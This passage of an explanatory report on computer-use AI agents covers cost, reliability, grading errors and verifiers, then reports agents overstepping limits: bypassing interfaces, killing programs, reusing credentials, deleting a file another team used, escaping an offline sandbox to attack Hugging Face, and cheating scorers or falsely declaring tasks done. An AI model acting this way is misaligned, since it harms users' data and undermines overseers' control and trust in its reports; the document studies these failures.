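The last column divides the time by the number of steps. At medium effort, the model wrote more than four times as many tokens per step as at low effort, yet each step took about as long. Much of a step's time is spent on work other than writing tokens, such as carrying out the action, waiting for the program and reading the new screenshot. The total time therefore depended mainly on the number of steps, and extra reasoning prevented many useless ones. At low effort, for example, the model repeatedly tried to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations instead of typing it.

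More reasoning saves time only if the agent would otherwise waste steps. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both low and medium effort, but medium effort roughly doubled its time and cost. On OSWorld 2.0, medium effort raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%. High effort added only another 0.2 points, but took 49% more time and cost 72% more than medium effort.

A faster connection to the computer can also fail to save time. An agent normally waits two or three seconds between sending an action and receiving the next screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues cut this wait to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, which was often too short for the program to respond. In one case, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" dialog, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and saw it only in another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. Extra waits and checks can use up the time saved. The models had no training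 at that speed, so this may change.

### When an attempt is worth its price

The falling cost of long tasks changes whether an agent is worth using. Suppose a person paid $30 per hour takes 1.6 hours to do a job, for a total of $48. In June, an attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72.40, more than paying the person.

GPT-6 Astra with Hybrid Computer Use, the interface by Wang and colleagues, completed 32.4% of tasks at about $10 each. On average, an attempt would save 0.324 × $48, or about $15.55, in labour. Subtracting the cost of the agent leaves about $5.50, enough to pay for 11 minutes of the person's time. The agent therefore saves money only if the person can tell in less than 11 minutes whether the task is complete.

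This estimate treats a failed attempt as worthless, which is too pessimistic when the agent has met most of the requirements. It also overstates the time saved per success, which averages less than 1.6 hours because agents complete short jobs more often than long ones. Prices may fall further. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces lower prices than for version 5.1 and output up to 30% faster.

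### Tasks on a personal computer

Most benchmarks leave out the years of messages, bookings and payments on a real user's computer. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) includes them on a computer built for Michael Scott, the office manager in the television comedy *The Office*. It has 17 web applications with their own accounts, 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food orders. The records are consistent with one another, so a trip to Philadelphia appears in the calendar, bank account, airline booking and chat messages.

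The 184 tasks are adapted from requests by users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In one task, the agent has to find out what Michael usually tips on food deliveries. In another, it has to work out whether he can afford two trips he has already booked, given his credit-card balance. A language model grades each attempt against a list of 3 to 13 requirements.

| Model | All requirements met | Average share of requirements met |
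|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% |

On tasks involving seven or more applications, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell to 36%, and GPT-5.5's fell to 4.5%. GPT-5.4 mini and both Qwen models completed none of them. These tasks also tend to need more steps and facts, so the number of applications may not be the only cause of the drop. Newer models would probably score higher, since Claude Opus 4.6 is several versions old.

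The results suggest that users shouldn't judge an agent by how well it handles one familiar program. Changing an address in one account is much easier than finding every account that still has the old address.

### When the grader is wrong

An automatic grader can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

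| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The overall rate has a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, and the rates for single benchmarks are less certain. Five further cases were too unclear to judge.

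One OSWorld task required the agent to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. In WebArena, the grader rejected a correct list of book recommendations. The AssistantBench errors came from live websites, including a search engine that stopped working and another that blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA.

Graders can also accept incorrect work. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a task requires the shortest walking route, but a checker that looks only at the places along the route would also accept a driving route. During development, they looked for such loopholes by hand, with coding agents and in recorded attempts, and also looked for correct solutions that the checks would reject. Language models decide only 11.53% of the OSWorld 2.0 score because the team found them unreliable as the sole judge.

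Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit gives no rate for wrongly accepted work. That rate matters more as scores rise. If $s$ is the recorded success rate, $e$ the share of recorded failures that were really successes, and $g$ the share of recorded successes that were really failures, the true success rate is

$$s(1-g) + (1-s)e$$

If an agent has a recorded score of 86% on OSWorld-Verified and 14% of its recorded failures were actually correct (the audit's figure), correcting those failures would raise the score by about two points. But if only 2.3% of its recorded successes were wrong, correcting those would lower the score by about the same amount.

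The share of an agent's recorded failures that are grading errors also depends on how many failures it has. Suppose a grader would fail 5 tasks out of 100 no matter what the agent did. Those 5 tasks would make up a tenth of the failures for an agent with 50, but half for an agent with 10. Grading errors could therefore account for much of the four-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and the leading system on OSWorld-Verified.

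## Why do agents fail on long tasks, and what makes them more reliable?

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, and agents detect too few of their own mistakes. In tests, clearer instructions, notes from earlier runs, practice and choosing between several attempts each helped at least some models. Several of these remedies depend on telling finished work from work that only looks finished, but today's automatic checkers often accept bad results.

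### How small errors add up

The simplest model of a long task has $N$ necessary steps. The agent gets each one right with the same probability $p$, regardless of the others, and never repairs a mistake:

$$P(\text{success}) = p^N$$

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.99$, the agent finishes 74% of 30-step tasks but only 5% of 300-step tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the agent's chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

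Solving for $N$ gives the task length $H$ at which the agent reaches a success rate $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length at which a model succeeds half the time from about 69 steps to about 693.

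Repairing errors has a similar effect. If the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and it finishes $0.998^{300} \approx 55\%$ of 300-step tasks.

### Why real tasks don't follow the formula

An agent's errors aren't independent. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) explains that an uncaught error becomes the starting state for later steps. For example, if an agent misreads a date in a tenancy agreement, every letter it then writes contains the wrong date. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that inserting wrong answers into a model's history made its later answers less accurate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that long runs tend to end either well or very badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what makes them go wrong.

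A better model has three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and beyond repair. At each step, a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$ or moves beyond repair with probability $b$, so the agent eventually repairs a share $r/(r+b)$ of its errors. With $r = 0.20$ and $b = 0.05$, that share is the 80% used above. If $r$ drops to 0.05, the agent repairs only half of its errors, and its success rate over 300 steps falls from 55% to about 22%.

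Agents seem to have a low $r$. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six models by having them resume their own unfinished runs after they had made a mistake. Without a hint, they noticed something was wrong in only 19.8% to 37.7% of cases, and took 9 to 42 steps on average to notice. Most failures began with a bad decision rather than a missed click, and a bad decision produces no error message.

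*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports almost the opposite: computer-use agents notice their errors but stay stuck, while coding agents overlook theirs but recover because their tools return detailed feedback. Different kinds of error may explain the disagreement, since an agent can easily see that a button did nothing but not that it picked the wrong receipt. In the same study, current models couldn't reliably find the first mistake in recordings of 20 to 200 steps.

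Tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, the benchmark of long desktop tasks, agents did badly on 76.3% of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours. But they also did badly on 44.4% of the tasks that take less than half an hour, and did well on only 11.1% of these shorter tasks. One obstacle is a pop-up that drifts across a travel website. A person closes it, but an agent clicks where the close button was in its last screenshot. Hybrid Computer Use's guard against stale clicks would probably miss this movement.

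### What went wrong in OSWorld 2.0

Yuan and colleagues examined recordings from their June 2026 tests to find out why agents failed. The agents could generally click and write code well enough. The problems lay elsewhere:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Lost constraints | The agent forgets a file format or naming rule from the instructions |
| Missed messages | While the agent fills in purchase orders, it ignores a chat message that changes the budget and the approved supplier |
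| Stale screenshots | The agent clicks where a moving pop-up used to be |
| Weak domain knowledge | The agent builds a bracket from an engineering drawing that looks right but has the wrong dimensions |
| Skipped checks | The agent submits a form without comparing it with the rules, or sees a fault and leaves it |

Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair. Reading the screen took 15.5%, working out how to use tools took 13.8%, and checking results took 9.8%. The low figure for repair doesn't prove that more repair time would help, because an agent can't fix an error it hasn't detected. GPT-5.5 stopped too early or without enough checking in 83% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 80%. GPT-5.5 assigned these labels and people then checked them. The labels cover only one run per task for each model.

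### An expense claim in 493 steps

One recording follows the expense claim from the previous section, which a researcher is making for a conference and a talk at Stanford. These were some of the main steps:

| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 9 | Read the account code for each type of expense in the policy guide |
| 102 | Opened a receipt that listed a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99 |
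| 139 | Opened an old claim to find the employee number and cost centre |
| 249 | Filtered the bank records to match four travel charges with their receipts |
| 274 | Ran a script that put screenshots of the evidence into three documents |
| 290 | Filled in the first page of the claim form |
| 492 | Submitted the claim with five expense lines and three attachments |

The portal accepted the claim and gave it a number, but the agent received a partial score of 0.76 because it had entered location details for the daily allowance incorrectly and some images were missing from the attachments. The task counts as a failure under binary completion, and a real finance department might well return the claim.

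No single step went obviously wrong. The agent read the rules at step 9 and needed them almost 300 steps later. According to Yuan and colleagues, agents often keep such details only in their compressed reasoning, where they can be lost before the agent produces the final document. Checking the form and attachments against the guide at the end might have caught both faults.

### Editing the file or persisting on screen

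The two models that Yuan and colleagues compared most closely failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 often changed files or program data directly, which was fast but sometimes broke the document. Claude Opus 4.7 used the visible interface more and often kept working without getting closer to a correct result.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on code, programming interfaces and files | 78% | about 37% |
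| Runs with repeated, unproductive retries | 56.5% | 90.7% |
| Runs that step or time limits cut short | 0.9% | 24.1% |
| Average partial score | 49.5% | 49.5% |

In the purchase-order task, for example, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude kept the workbook intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. Their average scores were the same, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either model's style in general.

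Both models are now out of date, but newer ones have similar faults. *EngiWorld* (2026), a September benchmark of engineering software, records how runs that scored zero ended. GPT-5.6 Sol had declared the task complete in 87% of these runs and Claude Opus 5 in 74%, compared with 40% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These are shares of each model's failures, so they don't mean that the stronger models failed more often. Weaker models more often ran out of turns before declaring the task complete. Agents also had trouble moving work between programs, and scores on tasks that required it were only 11% of those on single-program tasks.

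Agents also lost track of the task in two benchmarks from November. In *OS-Omni* (2026), one agent submitted the same bank transfer twice, and another made five bookings but duplicated one and left out a required one. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), the user's request can change during the task. For the models Terra and DeepSeek, pursuing an outdated target or acting on an unclear one accounted for 45.7% of failures in the live setting.

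### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Someone who wants an agent to update a spreadsheet every month needs it to succeed every time. Two measures separate this from occasional success. Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^$k$ is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ recorded runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

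$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}\textasciicircum k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With eight successes in ten runs, pass@3 is 100%, but pass^3 is only $56/120 \approx 47\%$.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent using GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It completed about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. On about 42% of tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

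Agents are much more reliable on some tasks than others. In a test that ran each task three times, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in 57.6% of all runs and completed 45.4% of tasks all three times. If every task had been equally hard and every run independent, it would have completed about 19% of tasks all three times. Users can therefore learn a lot about how reliable an agent is on the job they care about by running that job several times.

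An average score can also hide this variation. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the 278 tasks changed outcome, about 24 from pass to fail and about 24 from fail to pass.

Agents remain unreliable even without randomness in the model. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made three small models always choose their most likely output, OpenCUA's pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. Variation in the computer also matters, as cosmetic changes to the desktop cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

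Even successful runs can differ in ways that matter to users, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent's actions, time and cost stay similar from run to run. Similar actions make the agent's work easier to audit.

### Clearer instructions and external notes

Part of the variation comes from vague requests. "Make the heading bigger" has several reasonable meanings, and an agent may choose a different one each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested several ways to reduce this ambiguity. The table gives the share of OSWorld tasks that each model completed in all three runs:

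| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with feedback from a simulated user | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Feedback on what had gone wrong helped every model more than retries alone. These gains are probably larger than a real user would see, because the clarified instructions drew on the benchmark's checking script and the simulated user had access to the script's results. A real user may not notice a mistake until much later.

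An agent can also write requirements and findings to a file and reread it before finishing. In the expense claim, such a file could have listed the allowance rules and every image the attachments needed. Summaries of the agent's history are less dependable for this. *The Horizon Gap* warns that compressing the history can drop safety constraints, because they may seem irrelevant until the agent breaks them.

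The benefit of notes alone is hard to measure, since systems that keep them usually add other improvements. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested plans extracted from earlier runs of the same task. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi's rose from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round and ended at 66.2%. The researchers suspect that the model writing the feedback missed changes that Claude had made through code. The test also labeled each earlier run with its true result, which an agent wouldn't have in normal use.

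### Replaying a procedure that worked

For a repeated chore, an agent can reuse actions as well as notes. Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026), in *EchoPath*, built a system that turns a successful run into a procedure the agent can call:

1. An agent completes the task normally, and a checker inspects the result. EchoPath stores the run only if it passes.
2. EchoPath removes unnecessary actions and marks the inputs that may change, such as a name or address. The other actions stay fixed.
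3. When a similar task arrives, EchoPath finds the stored procedure and compares the screen with the state it expects.
4. For each click, it looks for a saved image of the target on the current screen and clicks there, even if the target has moved.
5. If it can't find the target, it asks a model to locate it. If the situation has changed too much, the agent goes back to ordinary planning.

Zhao and colleagues tested 159 stored procedures on the same OSWorld tasks at a different screen resolution. They compared EchoPath with Synapse, which gives the model an earlier run as an example but lets it plan every step again.

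| System, with GPT-5.5 | Success | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoPath | 91.2% | 20,370 | 127.5 seconds |
| Synapse | 91.8% | 586,386 | 315.7 seconds |

EchoPath cut token use by more than 96% and time by about 60%, but it didn't improve reliability, since success differed by only one task. The 91.2% success rate also isn't comparable with an ordinary OSWorld score, because the test included only tasks that had already been completed successfully.

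The check on the starting screen is a weak point. It accepted 49 of 50 suitable screens but also 11 of 50 unsuitable ones. Most of the unsuitable screens came from a different program, so a wrong document in the right program might be harder to reject. A replay works better for a monthly form that stays the same than for software that often changes its layout.

### Practising before the task

Replay doesn't help with software the agent has never used. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets agents explore such software first. One model proposes practice tasks, a second attempts them through code, and a third checks the results. The second model then records useful procedures, constraints and mistakes in files.

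Exploration has a broad stage, in which several agents practise different skills in parallel, and a deep stage, which concentrates on difficult cases. The system then freezes the notes and starts the real task on a reset machine, without changing the model's parameters at any point.

In a railway booking task, for example, the agent had to watch a table of seats. Columns widened when a seat was free, so the agent misread two of the five updates because it relied on fixed screen positions. It corrected the readings by finding the columns again after each change, and recorded that method for later tasks.

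| Test | Measure | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, 82 offline tasks | Partial score | 71.97% | 78.98% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 82 offline tasks | Binary completion | 37.80% | 42.68% |
| Agents' Last Exam, 67 tasks | Partial score | 83.75% | 84.82% |
| Agents' Last Exam, 67 tasks | Binary completion | 49.25% | 50.75% |

Binary completion rose by four tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and one on Agents' Last Exam. On OSWorld, the deep stage included attempts at the target task itself, so the test doesn't show how well the notes would help with a new task in the same program. Only 41 of the 82 tasks had new scores, and some of those came from retries. For at least part of the test, Zhu and colleagues selected tasks on which the agent had previously fallen short. Results vary between runs, so repeating such tasks would probably raise the average somewhat even without practice.

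A smaller test compared the stages on four tasks where performance had already improved. The average score was 65.52% after broad exploration alone, 56.50% after deep exploration alone and 74.54% after both. Practice takes extra computation, so it makes most sense for software that an agent will use many times.

### Choosing between several attempts

When an agent succeeds in only some runs, the harness can run it several times and have a judge pick the best result. With a perfect judge, the success rate would equal pass@$k$, or about 78% for the GPT-5 agent with ten attempts.

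Judging hundreds of screenshots is difficult. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* simplifies this by having one model compare the screens before and after each action and describe what changed. The judge then works from these descriptions.

How much extra attempts help depends on the judge that chooses among them. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) tested several judges on ten stored attempts at each of 14 agent tasks, which weren't limited to computer use. The best judge raised the success rate from 22.9% for a single attempt to 45.5%. With GPT-5.2 as judge, the rate was slightly lower than for a single attempt. Majority voting did best with five attempts and got worse with more.

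Running several attempts and keeping the best one also requires separate copies of the computer and its accounts, because choosing one attempt doesn't undo what the agent did in the others. An agent can discard nine of ten draft letters, but if it makes the same payment in ten attempts on a real account, choosing one attempt won't reverse the other nine payments.

### How far can an agent trust a checker?

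A separate verifier can check an attempt before the agent declares it finished. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that explores the program before deciding what to check, and can decline to give a verdict. It declined in 22% of OSWorld cases, which count as rejections in this table:

| Verifier | Successful attempts it accepted | Failed attempts it accepted | Accepted attempts that had failed |
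|---|---|---|---|
| A vision-language model judging the attempt | 75.0% | 27.9% | 31.8% |
| Automatically generated checks | 78.1% | 25.9% | 29.4% |
| VeriCUA | 71.3% | 13.9% | 19.7% |

VeriCUA halved the share of failures that got through, but about one in five of its passes was still wrong. The last column also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If $s$ is the agent's success rate, $a$ the share of successes that the verifier accepts, and $e$ the share of failures that it accepts, the share of passes that are correct is

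$$\frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)e}$$

With VeriCUA's OSWorld rates, about 84% of the verifier's passes are correct if the agent succeeds half the time, but only 36% are correct if it succeeds 10% of the time. A verifier's passes are therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where an agent most needs verification. Results on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, fit this pattern, as 57% of the attempts that the vision-language model accepted had failed.

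Human judges also make mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert reviewed 30 attempts that earlier annotators had marked as successful and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the task asked for an item with a picture of a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot. Agreement was even lower on whether an agent had worked in the right way, so a verifier that judges every step has less reliable labels to learn from.

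### When a helper misleads the planner

Every extra model adds a place where the agent can fail. If a planner chooses the right target 98% of the time and a separate grounding model finds it 95% of the time, together they get about 93% of clicks right. The grounding model is still worthwhile if the planner would have missed more targets on its own.

The planner can recover from a wrong position if it recognises the mistake in the next screenshot, but that is far from certain. In another version of their screenshot-ordering test, Pillai and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the three screenshots with an image from another recording. The best model identified the stray image and ordered the other two correctly only 65.7% of the time. Models also tended to repeat the order in which the images appeared. A planner with the same weakness may mistake an old or unrelated screen for progress and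 continue from there.

A false pass from a verifier is usually worse than a wrong click, because it gives the planner a reason to stop looking for errors. StateAct's final checker let through most of the imperfect results that reached it. In RSIAgent, false passes could also affect later runs. While filling in forms, the agent adopted the rule that a marker for missing data was a valid answer. The verifier didn't catch this, the rule went into the agent's notes, and later attempts reused it instead of asking for the missing facts.

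Zhu and colleagues had tried to limit such errors by hiding the agent's reasoning and notes from the verifier. The verifier inspects the machine directly, and the harness then restores a saved copy so the tests can't alter the work. For the final task, the verifier can also return "unverified", which tells the agent to gather more evidence before it stops.

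## What damage can an agent do without being attacked?

An agent with access to a whole computer can delete files, expose passwords, send messages in the user's name and copy one mistake into several programs while trying to do what the user asked. This can happen without an attacker, such as someone who plants instructions on a web page for the agent to read. In tests, the best recent models cause far less of this damage than models from months earlier, but two current models still take improper shortcuts in more than half of their runs.

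### Why the same mistake costs more

Browsers isolate websites from one another and from the disk, so an agent confined to one tab can damage only what that site lets the user change. Outside the browser, programs normally run with the user's permissions, and the operating system can't distinguish commands typed by the agent from those typed by the user.

| Mistake | In one browser tab | On the whole computer |
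|---|---|---|
| Deleting the wrong thing | One order or saved address on the site | A folder of documents, and its copies on any synchronised device |
| Exposing a secret | Information from that site's account | Passwords and access keys that other programs store in files |
| Contacting the wrong person | A message through that site | Messages from every email and chat program in which the user is signed in |
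| Entering a wrong fact | One wrong record | The same error in letters, spreadsheets and online forms |

The gap is smaller if the browser agent can open new tabs in the user's own browser, where the user may be signed in to a bank and an email account. But the agent still can't normally empty the documents folder or change the computer's security settings.

Errors also spread because files and applications on a computer depend on one another. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's workspace as a set of linked files, applications, records and messages. If the agent renames a folder of tenancy documents, a spreadsheet that links to them may stop working, and the user may not notice for weeks.

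### Three causes of damage

An agent that merely fails to change an address leaves the user where they started. Damage leaves the user worse off, and it has three main causes:

| Cause | Example | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the request | The user asks the agent to delete "the old letters", and it deletes letters about an unpaid deposit | A question about which letters the user meant |
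| Overlooking a side effect | The agent emails the right folder to the landlord, but the folder also contains bank statements | A check of everything the action would affect |
| Exceeding its authority | A website asks for a security code, and the agent searches the user's private messages for it without permission | A limit that the agent can't override |

A more capable model should misunderstand fewer requests. It won't necessarily respect limits better, since it is also better at finding ways around them.

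*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. It may have overlooked the other team, or it may have known about the team and deleted the file anyway. A warning about the other team would help only in the first case.

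### The OSWorld 2.0 safety audit

A benchmark score can miss this kind of damage, because a grader that checks for a finished report may not check what else changed. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore adds separate side-effect checks to some of its tasks. These cover leaked passwords and keys (fake ones the researchers planted), damaged documents, a full disk, unsafe programs left running, and weakened security settings.

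In one case, an agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, but one of the files contained a secret access key. In another, an agent had to mix audio on a machine with about 398 MB of free disk space. It noticed how little space was left but downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and ended up with no free space, which can crash a computer. The paper gives no overall rate for these side effects.

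It does give rates for two other behaviours, based on 216 recordings of two models each attempting the same 108 tasks. The agent extracted information that a program holds but doesn't display in about 14% of the recordings, and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5, tasks out of 108 | Claude Opus 4.7, tasks out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted hidden application state | 16 | 14 |
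| Bypassed the visible interface | 27 | 45 |
| – by changing the system environment | 6 | 35 |
| – by forcing a program to close | 11 | 12 |
| – by changing a program's internal state | 6 | 1 |
| – by using a hidden programming interface | 6 | 3 |
| – by reusing the credentials of a signed-in session | 7 | 5 |

Some tasks appear in more than one of the indented rows. Claude's higher total comes entirely from changes to the system environment. Without that row, GPT-5.5 would have at least 21 tasks and Claude at most 21.

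Many of these bypasses may be harmless. An agent that reads a table from a web page's underlying data gets no extra information if the user could have opened the same table with a click. StateAct, a system by Yang and colleagues, is designed to work this way, changing files and databases directly. *OSWORLD 2.0* itself accepts some workarounds as valid solutions.

Bypassing an interface is dangerous when the interface protects something. For example, a form may require a manager's approval, which a direct change to the database would skip. In one recording, an agent met an unexpected prompt, repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and ignored the warnings about recovering documents. On a user's computer, that could destroy unsaved work. The 33% is the rate of shortcuts, and the share of those that would have harmed a real user is unknown.

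### Requests that an agent should question

Some damage comes from doing exactly what the user asked. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) use the term "blind goal-directedness" for an agent's tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, possible or sensible in context. They wrote 90 desktop tasks, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior, and tested nine models on them, allowing up to 15 steps per task.

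A language model judged every attempt, first on whether the agent had shown blind goal-directedness in its reasoning or actions, then on whether the agent had fully carried out the undesirable action.

| Pattern | Example | Showed it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that appears only in context | Sharing meeting notes that also contain private notes | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous request | Running "the script" that tidies a folder, when there are two scripts and one deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
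| Contradictory or impossible goal | "Protecting" confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Agents carried out fewer of the contradictory or impossible requests partly because nearly half of those requests can't be done, but a failed attempt can be worse than a successful one. One task asked for 20,000 GB of swap space (disk space used as extra memory) on a 54 GB disk. After failing through the graphical interface, some agents tried powerful disk commands, and in some runs the machine could no longer start.

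Small models looked safer than they were because they often weren't competent enough to finish what they started. Llama-3.2-11B showed blind goal-directedness in 88.8% of tasks but carried out the action in only 17.7%, compared with 85.5% and 45.5% for GPT-5. A better tool for finding buttons could therefore make a weak agent more dangerous unless its judgment also improves.

Shayegani and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the agent's instructions. In the strongest version, they told the agent to pause before each step and consider whether to continue. That cut GPT-4.1's rate of blind goal-directedness from 84.4% to 44.4% and Claude Opus 4's from 63.3% to 21.1%. These are large improvements for a few sentences of text, but the rates are still high.

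The recordings show one reason warnings aren't enough. With a similar warning in its instructions, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure and named a safer setting, but then typed the insecure command anyway. In other runs, the agent acknowledged the problem and went ahead on the grounds that the user had asked for it.

The 80.8% average is a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The judge was also slightly too strict. It flagged every case that human reviewers found, but about one in eleven of its positive verdicts was wrong.

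### How current models compare

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it published a newer comparison of how often each model produced a bad outcome on the company's own computer-use tasks. Auto-review is an automatic safeguard that can refuse an agent's action.

| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | not given |
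| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so an ordinary user should see much lower rates. To compare companies, it ran all the models in the same generic harness, without the protections its products normally include. That makes the comparison fairer, but OpenAI still designed the test and chose the tasks on which its rivals did worse.

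At a rate of 2.4% per task, the chance of at least one bad outcome over 30 such tasks would be about 52% if the risks were independent.

An outside test gives a similar picture of OpenAI's models, but it measures only how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

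| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom is too large to be noise. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

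The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash should worry anyone who chooses an agent by price and benchmark score. In the speed tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, it matched GPT-6 Astra's best OSWorld score for less than a sixth of the cost. Gray Swan's scenarios aren't limited to desktop work, so the model may cheat more or less often on a desktop. But a user would need to check for cheating before giving it access to important files.

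### Incidents outside the intended limits

In the best-known incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can exploit software flaws. Faisal reports that they escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. About 1,200 of the agents, which should have been isolated, exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents had been involved.

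These agents clearly exceeded their authority to reach a goal, and they harmed a real victim. They were doing hacking tasks, though, so the incident doesn't show how often an office assistant would behave this way. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the authorised target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

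Researchers in Britain have seen similar behaviour. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

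Reports from ordinary users are more numerous but weaker as evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents from GitHub, Hacker News and the forum LessWrong. A language model sorted them by type and severity, and one report can have several types:

| Reported problem | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doing more than the user asked | 1,566 | 43.4% |
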